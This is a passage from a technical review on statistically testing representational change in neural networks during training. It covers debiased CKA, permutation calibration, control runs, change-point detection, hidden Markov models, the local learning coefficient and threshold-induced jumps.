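H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**)/((n−1)(n−2)) − 2 **1**ᵀKL**1**/(n−2)] / (n(n−3)).

The first term adds up the products of matching entries, and the other two centre the data without bringing the diagonal back. Debiased CKA is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) × H(L, L)), which can fall slightly below zero. In the simulation by Tang and colleagues, debiasing reduced the score from 0.976 to 0.001.

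Murphy and colleagues tested the correction on real data by comparing two image classifiers with brain recordings from people who had viewed the same pictures. They then shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly for functional MRI and not at all for magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data. When the pictures and responses were correctly matched, it was slightly positive, but only for functional MRI. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) points out that a bias remains in the denominator when the recorded units are a small sample of a larger population. This affects brain recordings more than artificial networks, where researchers can read every unit.

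Debiasing does not remove the scatter, but repeating the measurement on several separate subsets of the inputs gives a simple estimate of it. Resampling the inputs with replacement is more common but risky for CKA, because it duplicates some inputs. Comparing an input with its duplicate is a self-comparison, but it sits off the diagonal of the similarity matrix, so the debiasing correction does not remove it. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that 10,000 varied images were enough to give accurate linear CKA scores for a collection the size of ImageNet, which has over a million.

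### Calibrating a score by shuffling

The correction above works only for CKA. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure for any similarity measure. The researcher computes the observed score, s, then shuffles the rows of one representation so that each input's hidden state sits opposite that of a random other input, and computes the score again. Repeating this K times gives a null distribution for two representations with no relationship. The p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if there were no relationship, is

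p = (1 + number of shuffled scores ≥ s) / (K + 1).

The added 1 counts the observed score as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be 0. To express the size of the similarity as well, the procedure takes a threshold τ, the score that only 5% of arrangements exceed, and rescales:

s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

In the example with a true CKA of 0.25 and a measured one of 0.965, a threshold of 0.954 would give a calibrated score of 0.24. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their simulations. Calibrated scores for unrelated data stayed at zero for every measure they tried, and false alarms stayed at or below 5%.

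Comparing many layers and reporting only the best match also produces false alarms. If 24 layers each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 71%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which lowers that figure, but the highest score expected by chance still rises with the number of comparisons. Gröger and colleagues found this inflation in simulated networks of up to 128 layers, and calibrating each pair of layers separately did not remove it. They instead calibrate the maximum. In each round, the researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer, computes all the scores and keeps only the highest. The researcher then compares the observed maximum with these shuffled maxima, each taken from the same number of comparisons.

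The correction can change a conclusion. Earlier work had reported that more capable language models come to resemble vision models. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of models with 1,024 pictures and captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. A measure that counts only shared nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85, and they concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, accept the calibration but dispute this conclusion. They built a global measure that, like the neighbour count, ignores exact distances. It compares which pairs of inputs are linked in the shortest network joining all the points, and its upward trend also survived calibration. The trend weakened at both the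 local and global scales when they required the distances to agree too. Calibration therefore does not settle what a measure should compare. During training, the distances between hidden states could change a great deal while most nearest neighbours stay the same.

### How much change is ordinary

Shuffling the inputs tests whether two states are more alike than chance. Two checkpoints of one run will nearly always pass, because the later weights developed from the earlier ones, and they may pass even if the network reorganised in between. They would fail only if nothing detectable of the old arrangement had survived, and most claims of reorganisation require far less change than that. Testing those claims requires instead a null distribution that describes how much change is ordinary.

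Drift is the easiest part to measure. The researcher compares the change around acquisition with the change over other intervals of the same length in the same run. The intervals should come from a similar stage of training, because networks tend to change faster early on and when a high learning rate makes each weight adjustment larger. Drift can be considerable, as it was in OLMo after its accuracy levelled off.

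The choice of measure matters even more when comparing seeds. In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), language-model runs that differed only in seed had a CKA between 0.88 and 0.99 at each layer, but the median cosine between their raw activations was between −0.0004 and 0.0042, close to the zero expected of unrelated activations. The inputs were arranged similarly in each network but represented by different units.

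The same work also included pairs of runs that shared a seed. The two runs in each pair were identical to the last bit for 199 steps, and then one received an inserted piece of text. Averaged over eight seeds, the difference in loss between the two runs followed the same curve whether the text was fluent English or random characters. Any small disturbance makes two runs diverge, so divergence from an undisturbed run is not evidence that the network learned the content of the text. Testing for that requires a comparison with a run that received a meaningless disturbance of the same size.

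Either the error from finite inputs or the variation between seeds can be the larger source of noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variance between runs was roughly twice the variance from the limited number of test questions. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found the opposite when comparing image networks with human brain scans. In one late visual area, scores varied across five seeds with a standard deviation of at most 0.002. The uncertainty from the choice of images was much larger, with the difference between untrained and trained networks falling anywhere from −0.014 to 0.004, so the experiment could not show which kind matched that area better.

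### A test against control runs

The null distribution for ordinary change can come from control runs, training runs matched to the one studied except that the network cannot learn the task or never meets it. Suppose a researcher has one run that learned the task and 20 controls. For each run, the researcher measures the angular Procrustes distance between the same two checkpoints, one before and one after the task run's acquisition. The p-value is

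p = (1 + number of control runs that changed at least as much) / (20 + 1).

If the task run changed more than all 20 controls, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is the lowest p possible with 20 controls, however much the task run changed. If two of the controls changed more, p would be 3/21, or 0.14. Reaching 0.01 with a single task run takes 99 controls.

Using several task runs instead of one is far more efficient. With five task runs and five controls, there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten runs are labelled "task". If every task run changed more than every control, the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004, from less than half as many runs. The test also supports a more general conclusion, about what the task does to networks of this kind rather than whether one particular run was unusual.

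Both versions assume that the labels "task" and "control" would be interchangeable if the task had no effect. Selecting the layer or time interval with the most change in the task run can break this assumption, unless the researcher repeats the selection separately in each control run.

Extra checkpoints from one training run cannot replace additional runs, because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their history and each adds little new evidence. If neighbouring values in a series have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, 100 checkpoints give an estimate of the series average about as precise as one from 5 independent measurements. Trends add to the problem, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, whatever their causes. Randomly shuffling the checkpoints does not give a fair null distribution,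 because it destroys the smoothness that produced the correlation.

One remedy is a circular shift, in which the researcher slides one series along the other by some number of places and moves the values that fall off the end to the start. Each series keeps its smoothness, and only the timing between them changes. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) used circular shifts when comparing 14 models of electrical brain activity with each other and with vision and language models. The brain activity was recorded while six people watched a television series. In one family of brain models, larger versions appeared more similar to a vision model, but the scores from shifted data rose at a comparable rate, so the growth reflected smoothness over time rather than a better match to what was on the screen. With n time windows there are n possible shifts, including zero, so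 the smallest possible p-value is 1/n.

The method assumes that the series behaves roughly the same throughout. That may hold for a long recording, or for a recurrent network running under steady conditions. It rarely holds for training, which begins with random weights and ends in a settled state, so joining the end to the start creates a jump that never occurred. To test whether an internal change accompanies acquisition, it is safer to reduce each run to one number and compare runs. Gröger and colleagues note that their free shuffle assumes independent inputs. When inputs come in groups, such as tokens from the same document, the researcher should shuffle only in ways that respect the groups.

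### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers also used variation between seeds to judge the similarity measures. By 2021 the measures gave conflicting answers to basic questions, such as whether networks that differ only in their initial weights learn similar representations. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a measure should respond to changes that affect what the network can do (sensitivity) and not to other changes (specificity).

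Ding and colleagues first tested specificity on pairs of BERT language models trained from different seeds, each with 12 layers of 768 units. Projection-weighted canonical correlation, a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the representation, failed because it placed the seventh layers of two such models further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. CKA placed the two seventh layers closer together than the seventh layer was to the fourth or tenth layer of its own model. Procrustes distance did so only when compared with layers four or five away. Ding and colleagues suggest that a new seed mostly alters small, unimportant directions, to which CCA gives too much weight.

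To test the measures' sensitivity, researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. With every component in place, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A measure counted as detecting the damage once the distance it gave exceeded the typical distance between two networks trained from different random seeds.

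| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA thus missed most of the loss, as its dependence on squared variance would suggest.

These tests are too simple because they treat every difference between seeds as noise. Ding and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 30,480 comparisons. In each collection of networks or layers, they took the most accurate one as a reference and calculated how well its distance from the others correlated with the gap in accuracy. On the component-deletion task, the rank correlation was 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. When layer depth varied, CKA had the highest correlation, at about 0.9. They also tested 100 copies of BERT that shared their starting weights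 but were fine-tuned with different seeds. These copies did similarly well on familiar sentences but very differently on a set designed to defeat shortcuts. All three measures correlated with those differences, at 0.46 to 0.57, so some of the variation between seeds was a real difference in what the networks could do. On a test of numerical reasoning, no correlation exceeded 0.13.

Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure overall in Ding and colleagues' 2021 study, though the study covered only a few kinds of network and behaviour. Gröger and colleagues later found that the Procrustes score, like CKA, has a bias that grows with width. In their comparison of language and vision models, calibrating the score reduced its correlation with capability from 0.89 to 0.39. The 2021 study's method of setting a threshold has lasted. Ding and colleagues judged a distance by whether it was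 larger than the distance between two networks trained from different random seeds, rather than by its absolute size.

### Control runs and untrained networks

A change larger than drift and seed variation may still be unrelated to the task, because training also teaches a network the general statistics of its inputs and makes its weights grow or shrink. Separating these causes requires different control runs.

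| Control | What a change found only in the task run depends on |
|---|---|
| Labels shuffled once, then kept | A rule that links inputs to labels |
| Labels reshuffled in every pass through the data | Having a stable target to learn |
| Training data without the task's examples | Those examples, and not the rest of the data |
| Untrained network | Training of some kind |

*Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026) shows how closely the runs can match, although it studies the arrangement of weights rather than hidden states. For each seed, three networks started from the same initial weights. One trained on the correct labels, one on labels shuffled once among the examples, and one on labels reshuffled for each of 100 passes. All three saw the examples in the same order, and every shuffle kept the number of examples in each class the same. Using both kinds of shuffle helps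 because a network can memorise fixed random labels, and memorising may itself rearrange the hidden state. A change that appears with correct labels and with fixed shuffled ones, but not with changing ones, probably reflects fitting the training examples rather than learning the rule.

Untrained networks set a higher baseline for similarity than one might expect. Tang and colleagues compared seven language models with no common origin, using 200 questions, and found an average debiased CKA of 0.69. When they gave the same seven designs random weights, the figure was still 0.46, so much of the similarity required no training. In the comparison with brain scans mentioned above, the untrained network matched the earliest visual area better than a trained one did, by 0.031. A single untrained network is not always a dependable baseline. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) repeated its random-weights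 comparison with four seeds, and the results were stable for a vision transformer but varied more for two older designs, though the untrained averages stayed below those of the trained networks.

This baseline matters most for linear probes. In the colour-and-shape example, suppose the probe's target is the product of colour and shape, which no weighted sum of the two can recover. Two units that compute ReLU(colour + shape) and ReLU(−colour − shape) have activations (2, 0) for the red square, (0, 2) for the blue circle and (0, 0) for the others. The sum of the two units is 2 where the product is +1 and 0 where it is −1, so a linear probe on these units can recover the product exactly. A wide enough layer of random units offers many such combinations, and the probe has to find only one. Its success would show that the input contained the information and that the probe could learn to extract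 it, which was true before the network was trained.

This is why Billa's probes scored well on number comparison in networks with random weights. The useful measure is how much better a probe scores on the trained network than on an untrained one of the same design, with the same inputs and several seeds. If the probe scores 90% on the untrained network and 92% on the trained one, the hidden state may have changed very little in the respect being tested. If the untrained score is too high to leave room for any gain, the researcher needs a harder target or a weaker probe.

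Another kind of control tests the measuring method itself. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) asked the language model Claude to work out from a small network's weights what the network had learned. The test networks included untrained ones, for which the correct answer was "untrained", and trained ones whose hidden units had been reordered, which does not change the outputs. Any measure of change can be tested in a similar way before an experiment starts. It should find no reorganisation between a checkpoint and a copy with reordered hidden units, and it fails the test if it finds any.

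### Intervening on the hidden state

Even a change that occurs only when the network learns the task may be a by-product. In the earlier example, a probe could recover shape without error from the hidden state (3 × colour, 1 × shape). But if the readout gives the second unit a weight of zero, the network doesn't use that unit. Measurements of the hidden state alone cannot show whether the network uses it. An intervention can test this by altering part of the hidden state and recording what happens to the answers.

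In the simplest form, removal, the researcher sets the second unit to zero for every input. If the network can no longer distinguish squares from circles but still sorts by colour, its shape answers depend on that unit. The colour test matters because a crude enough change to the hidden state would damage every answer.

Transplanting an activation tests a more specific prediction than removing it. The researcher runs the network on a red circle but replaces the second unit's activation with the one from a red square. If the readout gets the shape from that unit, the network should now give a particular wrong answer, "square". Removing the activation tests only whether performance drops, which many kinds of damage can cause. A transplant also leaves the unit at a value it takes in normal use.

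Interventions need their own null distribution. The usual control removes a random part of the network of the same size, but *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows that a single random removal can be unreliable. The paper studied induction circuits, pairs of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. Its control removed the same number of heads from each layer, chosen at random. In the one-billion-weight Pythia model, the score on the induction test was 36% after removing the first random set of heads, but averaged 8% across eight other sets. In an OLMo model of similar size, scores varied little between sets, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The paper recommends testing at least five random sets whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect.

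A negative result is harder to interpret. If removing a direction doesn't hurt performance, the network may not use that direction, or it may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere. Removing the direction and the copy at once would distinguish the two cases, if the researcher can find the copy.

Intervening on a finished network shows that its behaviour now depends on the new arrangement, but not that the network learned the task because the arrangement appeared. Testing the second claim requires intervening during training, for instance by holding the relevant directions fixed and checking whether the network learns the task later or not at all. This constraint may slow learning in general, so a fair comparison would hold an equal number of unrelated directions fixed in a matched run.

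## Finding when the change happened

Control runs and interventions can show that a change is real, but not when it happened. To find out when, researchers compute one number per checkpoint, such as the effective dimension or the CKA with the first checkpoint, and look for the training step at which the pattern in these numbers changes. Judging this by eye from a plot is unreliable, because people tend to see jumps in both noise and smooth curves. Researchers can instead use general statistical tools that work on any series, or signals designed for neural networks.

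### Splitting a series where it breaks

The simplest kind of change-point detection assumes that a series stays at one level, apart from noise, and then jumps to another. Suppose eight checkpoints give the values 2, 3, 2, 3, 8, 9, 8, 9. Their mean is 5.5, and the sum of squared deviations from it is 74. If the series is split after the fourth value, the two halves have means of 2.5 and 8.5, and the sum of squared deviations from those means is only 2. The detector tries every split and keeps the one that lowers the sum most. Some split will lower the sum slightly even in pure noise, so the detector reports a change only if the drop exceeds a chosen penalty, P.

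To allow for several changes, the detector minimises

Σ (squared error within each segment) + P × (number of change points).

Binary segmentation approximates the best set of splits by finding the best single split and then repeating the search within each part. PELT (pruned exact linear time) finds the best set exactly. It builds up the set from solutions for shorter stretches of the series and discards positions that can no longer belong to it.

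CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is an older method that compares the mean before each candidate position with the mean after it. If there are T values and the split falls after the t-th, then

drop in squared error = (t(T − t)/T) × (mean after − mean before)².

In the example, this is (16/8) × 6² = 72, which equals 74 − 2. CUSUM and squared error therefore give the same position for a single jump if CUSUM includes the weighting factor t(T − t)/T.

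Now suppose the series is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8. The squared error is 42 without a split and 10 with a split in the middle. With any penalty below 32, the detector reports a change between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, although the series rose by the same amount at every step. With a penalty of 3, binary segmentation cuts the ramp into four stages and PELT cuts it into three.

A researcher should therefore fit a straight line before accepting a change point.

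| Series | Error with one level | Error with one split | Error with a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 2, 3, 8, 9, 8, 9 | 74 | 2 | 14.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 42 | 10 | 0 |

The split fits the first series much better than the line does, and the line fits the second perfectly. The comparison slightly favours the split because it has three adjustable numbers (two means and a position) and the line has two. The usual choices of penalty assume that noise is independent from one checkpoint to the next. Neighbouring checkpoints are correlated, so it is safer to set the penalty high enough that the detector finds nothing in most control runs.

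Two detectors can give very different dates for the same series. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a language model on 100 million words and tracked whether it assigned higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, in 67 categories of sentence pairs. In nine categories, the correct preference appeared only late in training. One detector, CUSUM, dated the change in these categories to step 20,367 on average, out of 30,800, while another, from the ruptures software library, dated it to step 6,994.

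Part of the disagreement probably arises because the version of CUSUM used left out the weighting factor. On the ramp from 1 to 8, the difference between the two means is exactly 4 wherever the split falls, so without the factor, noise alone would determine the date. Noise has the most influence near the ends of a series, where one of the means is calculated from few checkpoints. Many of the CUSUM dates that Manna and colleagues list for correctly learned categories are indeed at step 350 or at step 20,000 or later, whereas the ruptures dates all lie between steps 3,450 and 9,750.

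The ruptures dates average between 6,200 and 7,000 steps whether a category separated correctly early, correctly late or in the wrong direction. Manna and colleagues argue that most of the model's grammatical structure settles at about that time. But their checkpoints are closer together early in training, which could also bias the detector towards similar dates.

### What the spacing of checkpoints does

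Researchers often save checkpoints at step numbers that grow by a constant factor, because networks change fastest early in training. Most detectors treat these checkpoints as evenly spaced, which can make a smooth change look like a jump.

Suppose a quantity follows 1 − e^(−t/1000), where t is the training step. It rises fastest at the start and slows down steadily, with no break. At steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, its values are 0.001, 0.010, 0.095, 0.632, 1.000 and 1.000. If these values are plotted against checkpoint number, they seem to jump around step 1,000. A split between steps 100 and 1,000 removes 92% of the squared error and leaves 0.096. A straight line through the six evenly spaced points leaves more error, 0.126, so the straight-line check also fails to show that the change is gradual here. The researcher needs to fit a smooth curve to the actual step numbers.

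Plotting the series against training steps on both a linear and a logarithmic axis also helps. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare to test whether an abrupt change could be seen without a logarithmic axis. They report a distinct transition on a linear axis in statistics of the words the model produced. Those statistics describe outputs, so they do not date a change in the hidden state. But a linear axis squeezes the first few hundred steps into a narrow strip at the left edge, which makes early changes hard to see.

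*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) measures how abruptly information becomes readable from one layer to the next. Rahbar trains a linear probe at every layer, fits an S-shaped curve to the probes' accuracy against depth, and uses the curve's steepness as the index. Shuffling the labels reduced the average index in finished models from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index does respond to real structure in the data. To study training, Rahbar computed the index at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. The checkpoints were at step 0, at steps doubling from 1 to 512 and from 1,000 to 64,000, and at step 143,000.

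In the model with 410 million weights, PELT placed a change at step 256, where the mean index rose from 39.57 to 66.02. Rahbar interprets this as an early phase of training, before induction circuits form at around step 2,000. However, the index peaked near 300 at step 1,000, which Rahbar considers a likely artefact of fitting curves to noisy accuracies. The ten checkpoints from step 256 onwards average 66.02, but without the peak the other nine average about 40, almost the same as the mean before step 256.

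The reported change therefore depends on one doubtful value. If PELT measured fit by squared error, the peak alone contributes about 18 times as much error as the split removes. PELT could not put the peak in its own segment because Rahbar required at least three checkpoints per segment. Step 256 is also the middle checkpoint of the 19, although it comes less than 0.2% of the way through training. From step 4,000 the index mostly stayed between 10 and 30, below its starting level, so a single upward shift describes the series badly.

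PELT found no change in the model with 1.4 billion weights, even though the index reached about 291 within the first 1,000 steps and stayed near zero from step 4,000 onwards. That looks like a larger shift than the one PELT found in the smaller model. Rahbar suspects that the extreme early values are fitting artefacts too. To save computing time, Rahbar used only 200 sentences per task at each checkpoint. Repeating the analysis with several seeds and more examples per probe would show whether the result for either model is stable.

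### Hidden Markov models of training

A change-point detector usually divides one series from one run. A hidden Markov model can combine several measurements and many runs, and it allows a run to return to an earlier condition. The model assumes that each checkpoint belongs to one of K unobserved states, here called latent states to keep them apart from the network's hidden state. If s_t is the latent state at checkpoint t and z_t is the list of measurements there, then

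P(s_t = j | s_{t−1} = i) = A_ij,  z_t | (s_t = k) ~ N(μ_k, Σ_k).

The matrix A holds the probabilities of moving between latent states. Each latent state k has its own typical measurements, μ_k, and spread around them, Σ_k. An algorithm adjusts these numbers to make the observed measurements as probable as possible, then infers the most likely sequence of states.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this way of analysing training runs in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. Their inputs were 14 summaries of a network's weights, such as their average size, their variance and the spread of each weight matrix's singular values. They trained each kind of network with 40 seeds, standardised the summaries and held out a fifth of the runs. They chose the number of latent states by computing the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a good fit and penalises extra parameters, on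 the held-out runs.

Networks trained on addition modulo 113 learn to output the remainder when a sum is divided by 113. All runs began in one latent state and reached low error in another. The fastest runs moved directly between the two, while the slowest passed through two other states on the way. Hu and colleagues call a latent state a detour if some runs succeed without visiting it and if runs that spend longer in it take longer to succeed. On the direct route, the overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations. The slower routes began with either a smaller fall, of 0.59, or a larger one, of 2.08.

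The method can also divide smooth training into states. On a standard image-classification task, where Hu and colleagues describe the training dynamics as smooth, all 40 runs passed through the same states in the same order, and the size of the weights rose at every transition. As with the ramp from 1 to 8, several fixed levels can approximate a gradual rise better than one level can, so the number of inferred states may differ from the number of breaks. The held-out runs test whether the description carries over to new seeds, but a smooth drift that repeats across seeds would also pass this test. The method's inputs are summaries of the weights, so a boundary between latent states need not coincide with a reorganisation of the representation.

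Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, used the same kind of model to recover periods in changing data from the weights of networks trained on it. The networks sorted Reddit posts into six kinds of true or misleading content and Yelp reviews by star rating. Guan cut the Reddit data into 35 windows of 60 days and the Yelp data into 56 windows of 90 days, then trained ten separate networks on each window. The sequence therefore follows calendar time across different networks, not training time within one network.

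Before fitting the hidden Markov model, Guan reordered each network's hidden units to match those of the others, reduced the weights to three principal components and averaged over the ten seeds. The three components accounted for only about 11% of the variance in the weights. The model could stay in a latent state or advance to the next, but could not return to an earlier one. The fitted model had 11 states for the Reddit data and 16 for the Yelp data, one of which was never used.

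To check the states, Guan tested each network on every window other than the one it was trained on. On a 0-to-1 score averaged over the classes, networks did better by 0.109 on Reddit and 0.018 on Yelp when the training and test windows belonged to the same state. Windows in the same state are also closer in time, so Guan then compared only pairs of windows that were equally far apart. The advantage shrank to 0.027 and 0.006, but when Guan shuffled which pairs counted as sharing a state, an advantage that large almost never appeared. An advantage also remained after Guan adjusted for differences in how common each class was.

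Cutting the calendar into the same number of equal blocks worked nearly as well. The advantages were 0.104 on Reddit and 0.017 on Yelp, so most of the benefit came from grouping neighbouring windows rather than from the inferred boundaries. The same comparison would be a useful check on any hidden Markov model of a training run, because equal blocks of checkpoints will also contain similar networks if the network changes smoothly during training.

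### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) offers a way to look for stages of training without choosing a feature of the hidden state in advance. It describes how many ways there are to change the weights slightly while keeping the loss, the error that training minimises, close to its current value. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

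V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c and m are constants and λ is the LLC. For one weight w with loss w², the loss stays within ε as long as w is between −√ε and √ε. The volume is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. A flatter loss of w⁴ gives 2ε^(1/4) and a λ of 1/4, and a weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. With d weights that each curve the loss in the ordinary way, λ is d/2, so twice the LLC can be read as the number of effective parameters.

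Large networks have too many weights for anyone to calculate this volume directly. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used an existing estimator:

λ̂ = nb × (average loss near w* − loss at w*).

Here w* is the checkpoint's weights, n is the number of training examples and b controls how strongly the procedure favours low loss. Starting from w*, a sampler takes small training steps with added random noise, while a pull of strength γ keeps it close. If most directions are flat, the loss barely rises as the sampler moves away from w*, and the estimate is low. For the loss w² without the pull, the average rise is 1/(2nb), so the estimate is 1/2, which is the correct value.

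The theory applies to weights at a local minimum, but during training the loss can usually still fall. The sampler may then find lower losses nearby, which pushes the estimate down. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates when the pull is strong enough, but the pull also changes the estimate, in the example from 1/2 to nb/(2nb + γ). Values from different checkpoints are therefore comparable only if the settings stay the same.

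Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve and placed stage boundaries at its plateaus, where the slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. The slope against log t is t times the slope against t, so an exact plateau is flat on either axis, but whether a near-plateau counts depends on the axis because a fixed threshold on the logarithmic slope is stricter later in training.

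They first applied the method to a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, a transformer with only attention layers. The table lists the five stages they found and the changes they then identified in each.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the current one alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Uses positions and learns common short phrases |
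| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | The induction circuit is complete and the model uses patterns in its context |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | None found |

In LM2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared directions of the residual stream, before any measurable change in the attention patterns or outputs related to the circuit. The LLC fell during LM3, which suggests that the model became simpler, though Hoogland and colleagues could not explain how.

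The second network had about 50,000 weights and learned to fit a linear relationship to examples in its input. It also went through five stages. In the first it ignored the examples, and in the second, from step 1,000 to step 40,000, it learned to use them. In the next two stages many weights in its final normalisation layer fell to zero, so the output came to depend on only a few directions of the residual stream. The LLC fell sharply at the same time. For both networks, runs with different seeds divided into similar stages.

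These matches are good evidence that the stages are meaningful, although Hoogland and colleagues searched for the internal changes after drawing the boundaries. The word "drives" in their title is stronger than their evidence, and they leave establishing a causal connection to future work.

Billa tested whether the LLC predicts when a network will acquire a task. In the smallest network in the study, which has 405,000 weights, the LLC showed no distinct event before the network acquired a task. However, Billa describes the LLC's course inconsistently. In the main text, it peaks near step 400 and then declines, but in a figure caption it rises together with accuracy. Billa also cites *Grokking as a phase transition between competing basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), which likewise found that the LLC tracks transitions without predicting them.

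These results are consistent with the claim by Hoogland and colleagues, which was only that the LLC changes when the model does. Their method also works best in hindsight, because a plateau can be recognised only once the curve starts to move again. The LLC is therefore better for dividing a finished run into stages than for forecasting the next one.

The LLC can also miss a reorganisation completely. In the two-layer linear networks described earlier, a change of weights can regroup the hidden states without affecting any output. That change multiplies the volume of low-loss weights by a constant but leaves the exponent λ unchanged, so the true LLC stays the same.

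### When a cluster model becomes ready to split

Yang's bifurcation signal comes from a Gaussian mixture model fitted directly to the hidden states. The model describes them as K round clusters with movable centres. The clusters share a precision β, which is one divided by the variance of each cluster. The mixture model learns alongside the network but does not influence it.

Suppose that all the centres sit together at the mean of the cloud. Yang shows that when they start to move apart along direction i, in which the hidden states have variance σᵢ², the curvature of the mixture model's loss is

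(β/K)(1 − βσᵢ²).

While this quantity is positive, moving the centres apart raises the loss, and they drift back together. The quantity first becomes negative along the direction with the largest variance, when β passes the critical value β_c = 1/σ²_max. The signal is the ratio β/β_c = βσ²_max. Once it exceeds 1, the assumed clusters are narrower than the cloud's width, and the centres can lower the loss by separating.

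Yang proves that the ratio must cross 1 if β, the precision, starts below its critical value β_c and three assumptions hold. β must eventually stop falling and stay above some constant, β_c must on average stop rising, and β_c must eventually stay below the same constant. The crossing then follows almost immediately, because β starts below β_c and ends above it. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting whether a particular network will develop useful clusters.

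A cloud without clusters can also produce a crossing. If the centres coincide and β has its best-fitting value, β is one divided by the average variance over all directions. The ratio is then the largest variance divided by the average variance, which exceeds 1 for any cloud that is not perfectly round. In the sixth layer of the Pythia model with 160 million weights, Yang measured a largest variance about 380 times the average, so a mixture model attached there starts above the critical value and never visibly crosses it.

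Yang's grokking experiments show the same limitation. The signal crossed 1 within 34 to 60 steps in all 15 runs, including three control runs that never generalised to unseen examples. The crossing may have been necessary for the other runs to generalise, but it did not distinguish them from the controls. The step at which it occurs also depends partly on the starting value and learning rate the researcher chooses for β.

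The signal was more informative in other experiments. When an image network's representation gradually collapsed, the ratio responded eight epochs (passes through the training data) before clustering accuracy did. Yang also tracked a sparse autoencoder as it trained on frozen activations from Pythia's sixth layer. How consistently a feature responded to one part of speech at step 178 barely predicted how consistently it did so at the end of training, with a rank correlation of 0.06. The correlation rose to 0.16 at step 261, which Yang takes as the onset of the transition, and to 0.41 at step 1,000.

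In the colour-and-shape example, the signal can stay the same even though the hidden states regroup completely. Before learning, the variance is 4 along colour and 0.25 along shape, so β_c is 1/4. Learning swaps the two variances, which leaves β_c at 1/4, and the signal does not change if β stays the same. Tripling every activation, however, divides β_c by nine, even though rescaling all activations equally does not count as reorganisation.

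### Jumps that come from the score

To tell whether an internal change came before a change in behaviour, researchers also need to know when the behaviour changed. A thresholded score can make this hard to judge because it can make gradual improvement look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this about abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as models grew larger, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). As Hong and Hong summarise it, a model's probability of answering correctly may rise smoothly while an all-or-nothing score stays low and then jumps.

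Suppose a network has to produce five digits and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If an answer counts as correct only when all five digits are right, the expected accuracy is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9, accuracy rises from 3% to 17% and then 59%. Both increases in p are 0.2, but the second raises accuracy about three times as much as the first.

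The same example shows why the logarithm of the probability gives a much earlier date for the change. If p starts at 0.1, the level of guessing, and ends close to 1, the logarithm of p⁵ reaches its midpoint when p is about 0.32. Accuracy is then only 0.3%, and it doesn't reach 50% until p is 0.87.

The gap Billa found between these two dates appeared in every task. Billa replies to Schaeffer and colleagues that the earlier date cannot mark when a network acquires a capability, because the network still fails most of the time at that point. This is a fair objection to using the midpoint as the date of success, but it does not answer the original criticism that a jump in accuracy is no evidence of a jump inside the network. An internal change that comes after the log-probability has begun to rise but before accuracy reaches 50% may simply accompany gradual learning. Researchers should therefore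 report both dates and check for a break in the continuous score.

Thresholds can also create false jumps in internal measures. If a feature counts as present once a probe's accuracy exceeds 90%, it will seem to appear suddenly even if the accuracy rose gradually.

### More data or more time

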